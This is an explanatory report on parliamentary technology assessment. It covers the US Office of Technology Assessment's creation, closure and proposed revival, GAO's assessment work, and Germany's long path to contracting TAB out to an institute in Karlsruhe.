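# Parliamentary technology assessment: Germany's TAB and ITAS, their counterparts, and lessons for standing AI advisory bodies

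## What is parliamentary technology assessment, and why did legislatures want their own?

Parliamentary technology assessment is the study, on a legislature's behalf, of a technology's likely effects on society and of how lawmakers could respond. A permanent office in or near the parliament does this work, or the parliament pays an outside institute to do it. The US Congress created the first such office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972 and closed it in 1995. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) has served Germany's federal parliament since 1990. The two offices have studied subjects ranging from generic drugs, the topic of OTA's first report, to a power cut lasting many days, which TAB examined.

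### What the term covers

Technology assessment (TA) is the study of a technology's likely consequences, intended and unintended, and of the choices open to decision-makers. The term first appeared in October 1966, in a report by a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, according to *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, a briefing for members of Congress (Hahn and Chalk, 1972). Hahn and Chalk caution that TA covers more than harmful effects, and that it is not a ruling on whether anyone should use a technology or a way of slowing one down. Joe Coates's 1976 definition, which the International Association for Impact Assessment reprints in *Technology Assessment*, emphasizes effects that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed".

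European practitioners found the term harder to define. In the TAMI project, which brought assessment institutes together in 2002 and 2003, they attributed the difficulty to everyone wanting their own question at the centre of the definition. They agreed to define technology assessment (TA) as a scientific, interactive and communicative process that helps the public and politicians form an opinion. Parliaments and other established institutions still make the decisions. In *Science Advice to Parliaments*, Armin Grunwald (2026), who heads both TAB and the research institute that runs it, distinguishes advice to political institutions from assessment that informs public debate, often with citizens taking part, and from assessment within research and development. Parliamentary TA is mainly advice to political institutions.

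One typical question in technology assessment, according to *Identity Shaping* (Hahn, Merz and Scherz, 2015), is what robots in nursing homes would mean for patients and relatives. A forecaster would estimate how many homes will have bought such robots in ten years. A safety engineer would test whether the robot can lift a patient without dropping her. An economist doing a cost-benefit study would compare the price with the value of the staff hours saved. An assessor wants all of those results, but also has to ask whether residents lose the conversation that used to come with being lifted, who may look at what the robot's cameras record, who is liable after a fall, and what happens to the care workers. The assessor then sets out what a parliament might do. It could pay for trials, restrict the use of the recordings, require the resident's consent, or spend the money on staff instead. Practitioners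 call such alternatives policy options when the report gives the consequences of each and recommends none of them.

The cost-benefit study comes closest to a technology assessment, but the two differ partly in what they have to count. *Technology* (1969), which the National Academy of Sciences wrote after Congress asked it to examine the idea of assessment, listed several theoretical problems that were still open, including how to balance conflicting interests and how to put even a rough number on the value of keeping future choices open. An economist can leave such items out of the calculation, but an assessor who did so would omit much of what politicians argue about.

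### Unintended consequences and the information gap

Legislators gave two reasons for wanting an office of this kind, and they are worth keeping apart because they support different conclusions.

One reason was worry about side effects. The 1966 subcommittee report, as Hahn and Chalk summarise it, cited unemployment caused by machines, toxic pesticides, pollution, the exhaustion of resources, radioactive waste, and invasion of personal liberty by electronic snooping and computer data banks. The subcommittee wanted an "early warning" system for both good and bad results. Its chairman, the Connecticut congressman Emilio Daddario, developed the case in 1967. He saw danger both in acting and in failing to act, since assessment might stifle useful inventions, but technologists often overlooked the risks of their own work and many of the larger effects could never be undone.

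The other reason was that legislatures had less information than the executive. Presidents and ministers have departments with many scientists, while members of parliament mostly have small staffs and rely on what the departments choose to tell them. In the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, Congress found that neither the federal agencies nor its own mechanisms were designed to give it "adequate and timely information, independently developed". As a result, according to Hahn and Chalk, the executive and industry made the detailed decisions that advanced technology, often together and sometimes for military reasons. Congress could approve or refuse funding, which Hahn and Chalk call a "powerful but relatively unselective instrument of control".

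The French Parliament shared the American complaint. In the early 1980s it debated the government's nuclear, space and cable programmes and concluded that it could not evaluate the government's choices. This led it to create its own office, according to the office's account, which Grunwald quotes.

Worry about side effects explains why a country would want technology assessment, but not why its parliament should have its own office, since a president could run one too. The Academy's panel agreed that any new structure needed close ties to both branches but disagreed about which branch should hold the central responsibility. The case for the legislature therefore has to rest on the information gap and on a conflict of interest that the panel saw in the existing agencies, which evaluated the same technologies they promoted or protected. The Federal Aviation Agency, for instance, was responsible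 for bringing about a supersonic airliner.

The panel proposed a body with the power "to study and to recommend but not to act". This body should not promote or regulate any technology. Above all, it should have no authority to clear new inventions, because the panel doubted that any agency with such power could withstand the political pressure. But the panel also wanted the body to be close to the centres of power, since nobody would listen to it otherwise, which the panel admitted was something of a paradox. Hahn, Merz and Scherz find the same ambivalence in OTA, which tried to establish itself as neutral and independent while having Congress as its main client.

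Congress was acting on an argument that had little experience to support it. Hahn and Chalk knew of only a few successful assessments of the kind Congress would need, and of no organisation that could serve as a model. They warned that it would be dangerous "to expect too much too soon".

### Why existing sources of advice did not suffice

Parliaments already had ways of learning about technology. Congress had a research service, where Hahn and Chalk wrote their briefing about two months after the Act became law. The briefing is typical of the service's work. It condenses the key documents for busy members, keeping the original wording where possible. A research service mostly reports what is already known, quickly, to whoever asks. Hahn and Chalk expected OTA to follow a slower and more ambitious procedure, in which the staff would define the problem, hire a contractor to study it, follow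 the work, evaluate the results and send the committee an analysis. The Act let OTA borrow help from the research service and the congressional audit office without changing the ordinary duties of either.

Committee hearings are more public. Members question witnesses they choose, often people who disagree, and Hahn and Chalk expected this adversarial method to remain valuable. But a hearing mainly produces a transcript, and nobody there is responsible for checking the testimony against the rest of the evidence. A temporary commission of inquiry can do this, sometimes with legislators and outside experts working together. But it covers one subject and then disbands, and its staff leave with what they have learned.

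A government's scientific adviser may be permanent and expert, but works for the head of government or a minister. An opposition member therefore cannot set the questions, and the advice comes from the government whose proposals parliament is supposed to check. A standing parliamentary office avoids these problems, but it needs money every year, including years in which few members ask it for anything.

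### The dilemma of control

Even a well-placed office has a problem of timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described it in 1980 and called it the dilemma of control. It is also known as the Collingridge dilemma. As Evgeny Morozov quotes him in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

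The effects of a technology become clearer over time, but the technology also becomes harder to control. In 1900, a legislature could have steered the car's development with a modest law, but no one could have told its members about smog or about suburbs where nobody can live without driving. Seventy years later, legislators knew about these effects, but cities, jobs and habits had come to depend on the car. Late control is difficult partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, identifies the obstacle as the groups that have formed around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

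The dilemma describes a tendency, and both halves have exceptions. Toxicologists can find some harms before a pesticide goes on sale, and governments removed lead from petrol when most cars ran on leaded fuel, though it took decades. The dilemma is still a useful warning to assessors, because Congress asked OTA for "early indications" of benefit and harm, at the stage when there is least evidence.

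Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma that did not depend on better forecasting. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with these remedies. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies that still work tolerably when someone has made a mistake, and to watch for the point at which a technology becomes entrenched. A system of many small plants, for example, leaves more room for correction than a few very large ones that need specialised and costly infrastructure. When little is known about a technology, experience with similar past decisions can also help to avoid big mistakes.

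If Collingridge is right, an assessor can help a parliament without knowing the future, by comparing how hard each option would be to reverse. That is often easier to judge than where each option would lead. Eleven years before Collingridge's book, the Academy's panel had urged that decisions about technology give more weight to preserving future options. The dilemma is also a reason for a parliament to have a permanent office, whose staff can return to a subject as the facts come in.

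### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Legislators may ignore a report even when it is timely and sound. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues examined why and concluded that researchers had worried too much about the credibility of their advice and too little about its salience and legitimacy. They developed the argument in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

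Salience is relevance to a choice the user is facing at the time. Credibility is technical soundness in the user's eyes. Lay users can rarely check the science, so they go by who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. Legitimacy is the user's sense that the process was unbiased and took the right people's values and concerns into account. All three are perceptions, so one party in a parliament may find a report credible while another does not.

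Cash and colleagues develop the idea from a simple case in which one scientist advises one official and mainly has to find out what the official needs to decide. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official must choose whom to believe. Adding a second official with different concerns raises the question of whether the process is fair. A parliament always faces this question because its parties want different things, so legitimacy probably matters more to a parliamentary office than to a minister's adviser.

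Strength in two of the qualities does not make up for a serious lack of the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment answered questions that were of little interest to its main audience, the parties to the biodiversity convention, who largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries began to question its assessment because so few of their scientists were involved.

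Efforts to raise one quality can lower another. When politicians help frame the questions, the answers are more likely to be relevant, but critics can more easily say that politics has biased the science. Keeping the scientists apart from politicians protects their credibility, but then nobody tells them what the decision is about. Inviting more groups can make the process fairer, but can also shift the focus to a problem the original audience did not have.

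The conflict can be avoided. In south-western Nebraska, where farmers were drawing down an aquifer, a local water district and a farm adviser spent years bringing the parties together. Farmers and state managers chose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal and university scientists built the models and kept their peer review, while district technicians supplied measurements from local wells. The result was relevant, believable and acceptable to the people it affected. By the late 1990s, several Texas districts without such go-betweens were ready to regulate pumping but lacked the information to persuade their voters.

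Cash and colleagues compared water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries, none of which involved a parliamentary office. They admitted that they had no formula for balancing credibility, salience and legitimacy, and they could not say how much of each is enough. Their terms are more useful for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one. In *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists uses them to diagnose OTA's failure. She argues that it earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience, because too few members of Congress used it.

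### The main bodies

European parliaments began to follow Congress in the 1980s. The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which links the offices, now has thirteen full members and twelve associates. Most of the associates are from outside Europe. The dates below come from Grunwald, except in the last row, which lists bodies that Hahn and colleagues describe as already at work in 2015.

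| Date | Body | Country or legislature |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1995 | Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) | US Congress |
| 1980s | Parliamentary Office for Scientific and Technological Assessment (OPECST) | France |
| 1980s | Danish Board of Technology | Denmark |
| 1980s | Rathenau Institute | Netherlands |
| 1980s | Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) | United Kingdom |
| By 1990 | Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) | European Parliament |
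| 1990 | TAB, run under contract by the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe | German Bundestag |
| 1990 | EPTA | Network of the European bodies, with associates elsewhere |
| After 1995 | Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office, which took over technology assessment after OTA closed | US Congress |
| By 2015 | Norwegian Board of Technology; TA-SWISS; Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA); Committee for the Future | Norway; Switzerland; Austria; Finland |

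## How did the US Congress build, close and try to revive its office?

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but never repealed the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. The office still exists in law, and Congress could reopen it by funding it in a spending bill. Members have tried several times without success. Whether they should bring back the same design depends a good deal on what went wrong with it the first time.

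### The design of 1972

The complaint behind the Act was about ten years old when Congress passed it. Senator Edward Bartlett had proposed a congressional science office in 1963 because committees often took expert advice on a programme from the scientists who had devised it and would spend the money. Peter Blair, who wrote a history of OTA, adds that many saw the new office as part of Congress's effort to win back power from President Nixon. Opponents argued that Congress's research service or its audit office could do the work more cheaply. These details, and most of the figures below, come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a history written for members considering a revival.

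Congress put OTA under a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, with each party holding three seats from each chamber regardless of which party controlled it. The director sat on the board without a vote. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate from one Congress to the next. The board set OTA's policies, appointed the director for up to six years, and could dismiss the director early. It could also subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. Most congressional committees give the majority party enough seats to outvote the minority, but the equal split on this board meant that neither party could use OTA against the other without votes from both.

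Only committee chairs, OTA's board and its director could start a study. A chair could request one on their own initiative or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members, and the director had to consult the board first. Other members of Congress had to persuade one of these people to request a study. The rule gave the small office some protection from hundreds of separate requests, but it also meant that most members never had a direct reason to deal with OTA.

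OTA also had an advisory council of ten members of the public and the heads of the audit office and the research service. The council reviewed OTA's work at the board's request. Emilio Daddario, who had introduced the first bill for an office and became OTA's first director, later testified that Congress had invented the council in a hurry and left its role unclear.

The advisory panels mattered more to the daily work. OTA assembled one for each study. According to Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists, the panels brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed with each other. Fred Wood, who worked at OTA, called this participation a bedrock principle of the process, but admitted that it took time, could fall short of full balance, and left some groups unsatisfied. Panel members mostly came from organised groups, and some later critics complained that OTA had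 no good way to hear from ordinary citizens.

Contractors did much of OTA's research. OTA could also require any executive department to hand over information and statistics, which partly closed the information gap that had worried Congress. The Act prohibited OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so its staff could only collect and judge measurements made by others.

The finished reports set out policy options. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University thinks this distinguished OTA from the National Academies, which usually bring experts together to agree on what Congress should do. In Peha's experience, many members want to see the arguments for and against each option and decide for themselves, rather than be told what to do.

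OTA began with $2 million in fiscal year 1974 and had $21.3 million in 1995, its last full year. In 2019 dollars, its budget peaked at $35.1 million in 1992. The staff grew from 42 in 1974 to a legal maximum of 143 from 1985 onwards. Higher figures from the early 1990s, up to 210, may include contractors. The office produced about 750 publications, or more than 30 a year, but that total includes background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. A full study reportedly took 18 months to two years, but that figure rests on press reports and later recollections, and the Congressional Research Service found no data to confirm it.

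### Early trouble and repair

Party politics affected OTA at first, even though its board was evenly split between the parties. Board members had their own aides working inside OTA, and a *New York Times* columnist accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency. Goldman, who went through OTA's archive, reports that by 1977 the board's Republican vice chair had quit, the founding director had resigned and Congress had cut the budget.

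OTA was still in trouble two years later. Senator Jim Sasser, whose subcommittee handled the budgets of Congress's own agencies, told a hearing in 1979 that colleagues kept asking him whether OTA was needed. They accused it of duplicating other agencies' studies and producing mediocre reports that ended up in a warehouse. There were also complaints that many of its contracts had run late or over budget. OTA replied that it hired contractors before it had settled what a study should cover, so it had to change the contracts as the study took shape.

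A House science subcommittee had reached the opposite view a year earlier. It found OTA essential and useful, and thought no other congressional agency could do the same job. But the idea for OTA had come from the House science committee, so this was not a detached judgement. Sasser was relaying what members heard and said about an office that many of them did not use.

John Gibbons became director in 1979 and made it a priority to stay out of partisan fights. The board stepped back from hiring staff and choosing advisory panels, though legislators still oversaw the office and its programme of work. Goldman credits this distance with repairing OTA's reputation, and she thinks earning trust took most of a decade.

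In 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. OTA faced its hardest test the next year, when it published a background paper by Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defense, on using directed-energy weapons for such a shield. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and experts from the missile defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned its technical accuracy. Gibbons asked three outside analysts to review it. They praised the paper and advised him against withdrawing it, and OTA declined the Pentagon's request.

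The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacked the paper that same year. It accused at least one OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting missile defence ahead of balanced analysis, and described the three reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence from the start. This is a reasonable objection to the review, because a director who chooses the reviewers can influence their conclusions. Yet in the same study, Heritage praised OTA's quality controls as about as careful as those of Congress's other agencies, and agreed that Congress needed analysis independent of industry, lobbies and the executive. It complained mainly about products that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. If Heritage was right about that, staff could work without interference from the board, but its Republican members had no part in the result and little reason to defend it.

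Views of OTA were still divided in 1988. An Associated Press headline called it a "nonpartisan player", while Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that OTA was obsessed with proving Reagan wrong about missile defence. The headline and the speech suggest that Gibbons had won over many observers but not the Republican right, though they do not measure how far Congress as a whole trusted the office.

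### Why Congress closed OTA

Republicans promised a smaller government and won both chambers in November 1994. The House committee that drew up Congress's own budget for 1996 left OTA out. Its subcommittee chairman, Ron Packard, called the closure "legislative rightsizing" and said the research service and the audit office could do the same work. He also said OTA had done a good job and had solid professionals.

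Two other Republicans, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, tried to preserve OTA's work without keeping it as a separate agency. Houghton's amendment would have cut 50 of 190 jobs, reduced the budget from about $22 million to $15 million, and moved what remained into the research service. The Senate's appropriations committee opposed such a merger because it thought the two organisations worked so differently that combining them would harm the research service. The final law did not include the transfer. President Clinton vetoed the spending bill in October 1995, saying that Congress should not take care of itself before the public, but signed an identical bill in November. OTA received $3.6 million to close down.

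The political scientist Bruce Bimber published the best-known scholarly account, *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, a year later. OTA answered to many committees and to both parties, and pleasing one could mean losing the support of another. Bimber argues that this gave it a strong practical reason to avoid taking sides, and that it mostly succeeded. In his account, the new majority closed OTA to show that it would cut Congress's own spending, not to punish partisan work. OTA was small, and few members of Congress were ready to fight for it.

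The 1995 debate largely supports the idea that the cut was symbolic. If Packard had objected mainly to bad or partisan work, he would have had every reason to say so, but he praised the office instead. The money was also trivial, since OTA's budget was roughly one dollar in every 70,000 that the federal government spent that year. But the wish for a symbolic cut does not explain why Congress abolished OTA and only trimmed its other support agencies.

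Later events count against Packard's explanation that OTA was closed because it duplicated other bodies' work. Congress turned to the National Academies more often for a while after the closure, but its use of them then fell back to the earlier level. In 2001 it told the audit office to run a pilot project in technology assessment, which would have made little sense if the auditors had already been doing OTA's job in 1995.

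Many people have suspected that bias was the real reason Congress closed OTA. Evidence for this includes the missile defence dispute and Donald Lambro's 1980 book *Fat City*, which claimed that OTA concentrated on Kennedy's interests and always reached Kennedy's conclusions. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* named perceived bias as the most significant reason for Republican opposition to OTA, but it was explaining why Republicans did not want the office back, not why they had closed it. Peha argues that the minority was bound to be suspicious of OTA, because Democrats dominated Congress throughout its existence and the office served the majority's chairs. This is somewhat overstated, since Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1987. Members may also have kept such suspicions out of the public debate, so the evidence cannot rule out bias as a motive. It probably mattered at the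 margin, by reducing the number of Republicans who would speak up for OTA.

According to Peha, slowness was the most frequent criticism of OTA from both supporters and opponents. A Congress lasts two years, so a study that took 18 months to two years could easily miss the vote it was meant to inform. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, complained in 2001 that reports too often came well after the decision. OTA tried to help sooner through briefings, testimony, memoranda and informal talks. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House, said in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful, but that did not help a chair who had needed one by a particular date. OTA had been slow for most of its existence, so slowness alone cannot explain why Congress closed it in 1995 rather than a decade earlier.

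Goldman blames the closure on the small number of members who used OTA, and the request rules make this plausible. Grant Tudor and Justin Warner, two policy analysts who studied the case in 2019, likewise thought that OTA's dependence on its board had limited its impact to a very narrow constituency. A few dozen committee chairs can keep 143 people busy for years, so OTA could have produced its 750 publications even if most of the members who voted on its budget had never used it. The 1994 election then made things worse, because Republicans took over every committee chairmanship and the Democrats who had commissioned OTA's studies lost the positions from which they could have protected it. The House did not appoint its half of the board in 1995, and the senators carried on alone until OTA closed.

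The evidence suggests that OTA closed when it did because of the promise to cut Congress's own costs, and that it was the easiest agency to give up because it had few users. Slow reports would have helped keep that number small. This reading fits both Bimber's and Goldman's accounts, though Goldman is arguing for a new office with more users and so has a reason to stress demand.

### The audit office takes over some of the work

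The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, mainly checks how well federal programmes work and how they spend their money. It set up a small centre for technology and engineering in 2000, and the next year Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border control technologies. After talking to congressional staff, GAO chose biometrics, which identifies people by traits such as fingerprints and faces. It followed its usual audit procedures and added two meetings convened by the National Academies, where 35 outside experts advised on the technology and its consequences for privacy and civil liberties. The report came out in November 2002.

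Congress liked the result but was slow to build on it. A 2004 Senate bill would have given GAO a legal mandate for assessments and $2 million a year. It died in committee, and the House rejected a proposal for a $30 million centre. In the same period, a Senate committee limited future assessments to those supported by the leaders of both chambers, a stricter test than OTA had faced. GAO did get $2.5 million for the work in 2008. By April 2020, it had published 16 technology assessments in 18 years.

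The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of 2020, Congress had never given GAO statutory authority to assess technology. Instead, it gave instructions in the reports that accompany the yearly spending bills, and in some years, including four in a row from 2011 to 2014, it gave none. This informal arrangement made the work easy to start but left it dependent on whoever was writing the committee reports.

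In 2018, Congress encouraged GAO to create a more prominent office for science and technology. GAO announced its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019. It planned to increase the staff from 49 to 70 by the end of that fiscal year and eventually to between 100 and 140, depending on how much work Congress requested. The upper figure is close to OTA's old limit of 143, but only some of the GAO team's staff assess technologies at any one time. The team also audits federal science programmes, writes guides on estimating the cost and schedule of engineering projects, and runs a laboratory for new auditing methods. It has since produced several reports on AI.

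The growth of the GAO team changed the argument about reviving OTA. A House committee on modernising Congress had recommended re-establishing an improved OTA. In a later progress report, it marked this as partly carried out because the GAO team was already providing assessments, short primers and staff training. A letter from the Office of Rep. Takano (2023) quotes that conclusion. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has led most of the recent attempts to revive OTA. GAO's success makes those attempts harder, because each improvement there gives members another reason to think that Congress has already solved the problem.

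### The 2019 study and the failed attempts at funding

Congress also asked for an outside opinion from the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), which advises governments on how to organise themselves. NAPA's study, published in October 2019, concluded that the speed and range of technical change probably called for more expertise inside Congress, while nearly every indicator of Congress's capacity was worsening. It recommended strengthening both GAO and the research service, and creating an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, with a council to coordinate the various bodies.

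NAPA did not evaluate reviving OTA because Congress had been building up GAO's capacity since 2002, though people sometimes read the study as a judgement against OTA. The study supports the view that Congress needed more help, but it offers little evidence on whether a separate office would provide that help better than a larger GAO team.

House Democrats meanwhile tried to restart OTA through funding alone. They proposed $6 million for fiscal 2020 (Cahlink, 2019), which the House passed but the final act left out. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) asked for $6 million again for fiscal 2026. They reminded the appropriators that an earlier attempt had passed committee by voice vote, usually a sign of little opposition, but had then been dropped from the final package.

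The $6 million requested is less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget after inflation. At OTA's old level of spending per employee, it would have paid for about 25 people in 2019 and would pay for fewer now. The sponsors presumably asked for what they thought they could get. But an office of that size could not repeat what OTA did, and if it started slowly or produced little at first, members might conclude that the idea had failed a second time.

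### What the revival bills would change

Takano and his allies also tried to redesign OTA. Their 2019 bill would have renamed it the Congressional Office of Technology, let any member request an assessment, and put more weight on speed, according to the summary in *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service. The bill attracted 51 Democratic sponsors and one Republican and died in committee, according to *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) on LegiScan, a legislation tracker. LegiScan records that a 2022 version also died in committee.

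The U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022) shows most clearly what the reformers wanted to fix. The table compares its proposed changes with the 1972 Act.

| Feature | 1972 Act | 2022 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may request a study | Committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting the board | Any member or committee as well; the board reviews these requests |
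| Party balance in the work | No rule | As far as practicable, equal numbers of studies for requests from each party |
| Quick help | No express provision | Briefings, informal conversations and technical help with bills, without board review |
| Unfinished work | OTA presents completed analyses | The office also presents preliminary findings |
| Who appoints the board | The Senate's president pro tempore and the Speaker of the House | For the senators, the Senate's majority and minority leaders jointly; for the representatives, the Speaker and the House minority leader jointly |
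| Publication | OTA may publish its findings | The office must publish the findings of completed analyses |
| Temporary staff | No specific scheme | Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research institutes |
| Overlap with GAO and the research service | Both support OTA | Both must also coordinate their assessments with the office |

The proposal to revive the office has a clause addressing nearly every old complaint. Letting all members make requests should bring in more users, and offering quick help addresses the complaint that the office was slow. The rules on party balance and joint appointments address suspected bias, and the duty to coordinate addresses duplication. The board would remain evenly split.

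Some of the bill's fixes could cause new problems. All 535 members would be entitled to request studies, so the office would have to turn many down, and each refusal could disappoint someone who votes on its budget. The bill let the office give priority to the most important subjects and required it, where practicable, to explain its decisions. If one party asked for many more studies than the other, the rule on equal numbers would force the office to refuse good requests from the busier party or encourage weak ones from the other, though the words "to the greatest extent practicable" leave it some room. No clause protected the office's budget, and Congress had ended OTA by withdrawing its funding.

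In the latest attempt, on 29 October 2026, Takano introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act with the Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster and the California Republican Jay Obernolte. The sponsors named AI, fusion energy and biotechnology among their reasons, in the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Arguing for the bill, Casten said he felt able to judge energy technologies himself, but not cybersecurity or the engineering of genes that spread through wild populations.

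*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the bill, H.R. 10946, would require the office to answer questions within two weeks. That is a large change from OTA's practice, since two weeks is enough to explain what is already known but far too short for a panel, new research and outside review. The office would also coordinate with GAO and the research service, and could employ scientists and engineers on leave from other institutions for up to a year. These short appointments would bring in people with recent knowledge of fields such as AI, but these people would leave about when they had learned how Congress works, and would expect to return to the companies or laboratories they had been advising Congress about.

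The bill specifies no funding. According to Will, the most recent funding request was for $6 million, and the sponsors introduced the bill with only about two months left on the congressional calendar. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

They have some support from outside their own party. On 19 November the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published a letter from a coalition asking the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers to restart OTA. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026) contrasts sharply with Heritage's attack in 1984, but a letter from think tanks doesn't commit any legislator to act.

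### Revive OTA, enlarge GAO's team, or do both

A revived OTA would have a board on which legislators from both parties share responsibility for the work, which GAO lacks. Peha thinks this is essential because both parties then share the credit and the blame. The office would also have a mandate in law, a tradition of giving options without recommendations, and no other duties. But Congress would have to build it almost from nothing, and spending at the level required has so far achieved little. Its budget would again be a separate line that a majority looking for savings could eliminate.

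Enlarging GAO's team would be quicker, because the staff are already there, and probably safer, because a team inside a large agency is harder to single out for abolition. It is less clear that auditors are the right people for the job. GAO has hired scientists and engineers since 1995, when Senator Daniel Inouye argued that it was an organisation of "auditors and accountants, not scientists". But its main work is still to check federal programmes and recommend improvements, and an emerging technology may have no federal programme to check. GAO also has no equivalent of OTA's board, so members of Congress have less say in what it studies and less of a stake in the findings.

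Supporters of the 2026 bill want a new office that would cover only technology and offer both fast answers and long studies. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, a statement published the day the bill was introduced, contrasts GAO, which mainly evaluates existing programmes, with the research service, which has to provide quick information on every subject before Congress. However, GAO's team already carries out long technology assessments, and the research service already gives fast answers on technology. Unless the three agree on who does what, an appropriator could repeat Packard's argument about duplication with better evidence.

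Other designs try to avoid the overlap by giving the new body a different job. In 2019, Tudor and Warner proposed a Congressional Futures Office. They wanted a successor that served more of Congress than the old board and chairs, not a simple restoration of OTA. Tudor's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (2026) argues for revival in the age of AI. In July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, published a draft bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*. It would create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, the same name NAPA had used seven years earlier. NAPA's adviser would have worked alongside a stronger GAO and research service. That is a smaller job than OTA's, and it leaves most of the long studies where they are now.

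With generous funding, the best arrangement would be to have both a board-governed office and a large GAO team, since each has something the other lacks. With $6 million, having both is harder to justify. About 25 people could not answer questions from 535 members within two weeks and also produce many studies like those that took OTA up to two years. They would probably have to concentrate on quick answers and policy options and leave most of the long assessments to GAO. That would at least give many more members a reason to use the office than OTA did.

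## Why did Germany hand the task to an outside research institute?

The Bundestag chose an outside institute mainly because that option changed the parliament least. It began discussing an office like OTA in April 1973, six months after Congress had created OTA, and took sixteen years to decide. Unlike OTA, which was an agency of Congress with its own employees, TAB runs on a contract. A research institute in Karlsruhe employs the staff, and the Bundestag can give the job to someone else when the contract term ends.

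### Sixteen years of motions

The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) tabled the first motion while in opposition to a coalition of Social Democrats (SPD) and Free Democrats (FDP). It called for an "office for evaluating technological developments" modelled on the American OTA. The Bundestag's *34. Sitzung* (1973), the record of the first debate, lists Christian Lenzer as the first sponsor and the research minister, Horst Ehmke, as one of four speakers. The governing parties voted the motion down in committee in 1975. According to a 2005 book by TAB's staff (Paschen, Petermann and colleagues), one of their reasons was that it copied OTA too uncritically.

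The objection had some substance, because the two systems differ. American voters elect the president and Congress separately, and Congress worried about an information gap between the two. In Germany the parliamentary majority puts the government in office and, as Grunwald points out, the same parties hold the majority in every committee. Their members can ask ministers from their own side for information, so the gap is within the Bundestag, between the governing parties and the opposition. Most of the proposals over the next ten years came from whichever parties were in opposition.

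Support for technology assessment shifted when the government changed in 1982. The CDU/CSU had proposed a small steering group the year before, and the SPD had rejected it in the budget committee. Within weeks of the CDU/CSU taking over the government in October 1982, the SPD moved to adopt the same motion, which the CDU/CSU no longer wanted. Petermann (1992), in *Technikfolgen-Abschätzung im Deutschen Bundestag*, lists this among a dozen or so initiatives. He calls it a legend that technology assessment serves only the opposition, since the governing parties could have used an evenly controlled office just as well. He is right that they could have used it, but they needed it less than the opposition did and had little reason to fund an office that would also inform their critics.

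The proposals for the office became smaller over time. In 1975 the CDU/CSU asked for a commission of six members of parliament and six non-voting experts, and in 1978 the parties jointly proposed a working group with DM 1 million. By 1984 the FDP wanted only four or five staff on temporary contracts, and even that drew objections of "no bureaucracy". The Greens, by contrast, asked for a sum equal to 5 per cent of the government's development programmes.

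Meanwhile, the office's aims grew from helping one committee monitor research spending to helping every committee, shaping the course of technical change and winning back public trust. Petermann complains that members flew to Washington to look at OTA in every parliamentary term, as if no one had reported back from the previous trip. He thinks the arguments about organisation were mostly a pretext, because any design could have passed if enough members had wanted one, and the reversal of 1982 supports this view.

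### The plan of 1986 and its critics

In 1984 the parties on the research committee agreed to pass the question to a commission of inquiry, in which members of parliament and outside experts both vote. The Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung und Technologie* (1985) dealt with two motions, one from the CDU/CSU, FDP and Greens and another from the SPD, so by then every party had backed a motion.

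The commission agreed unanimously on a plan in 1986. A steering body of members and experts would choose the subjects, and a scientific unit inside the Bundestag's administration would commission studies, conduct some itself and explain the results to members. The unit would have 15 permanent and 15 temporary staff. Advisory boards would include representatives of the public, and the arrangement would cost DM 10 million a year once it was running.

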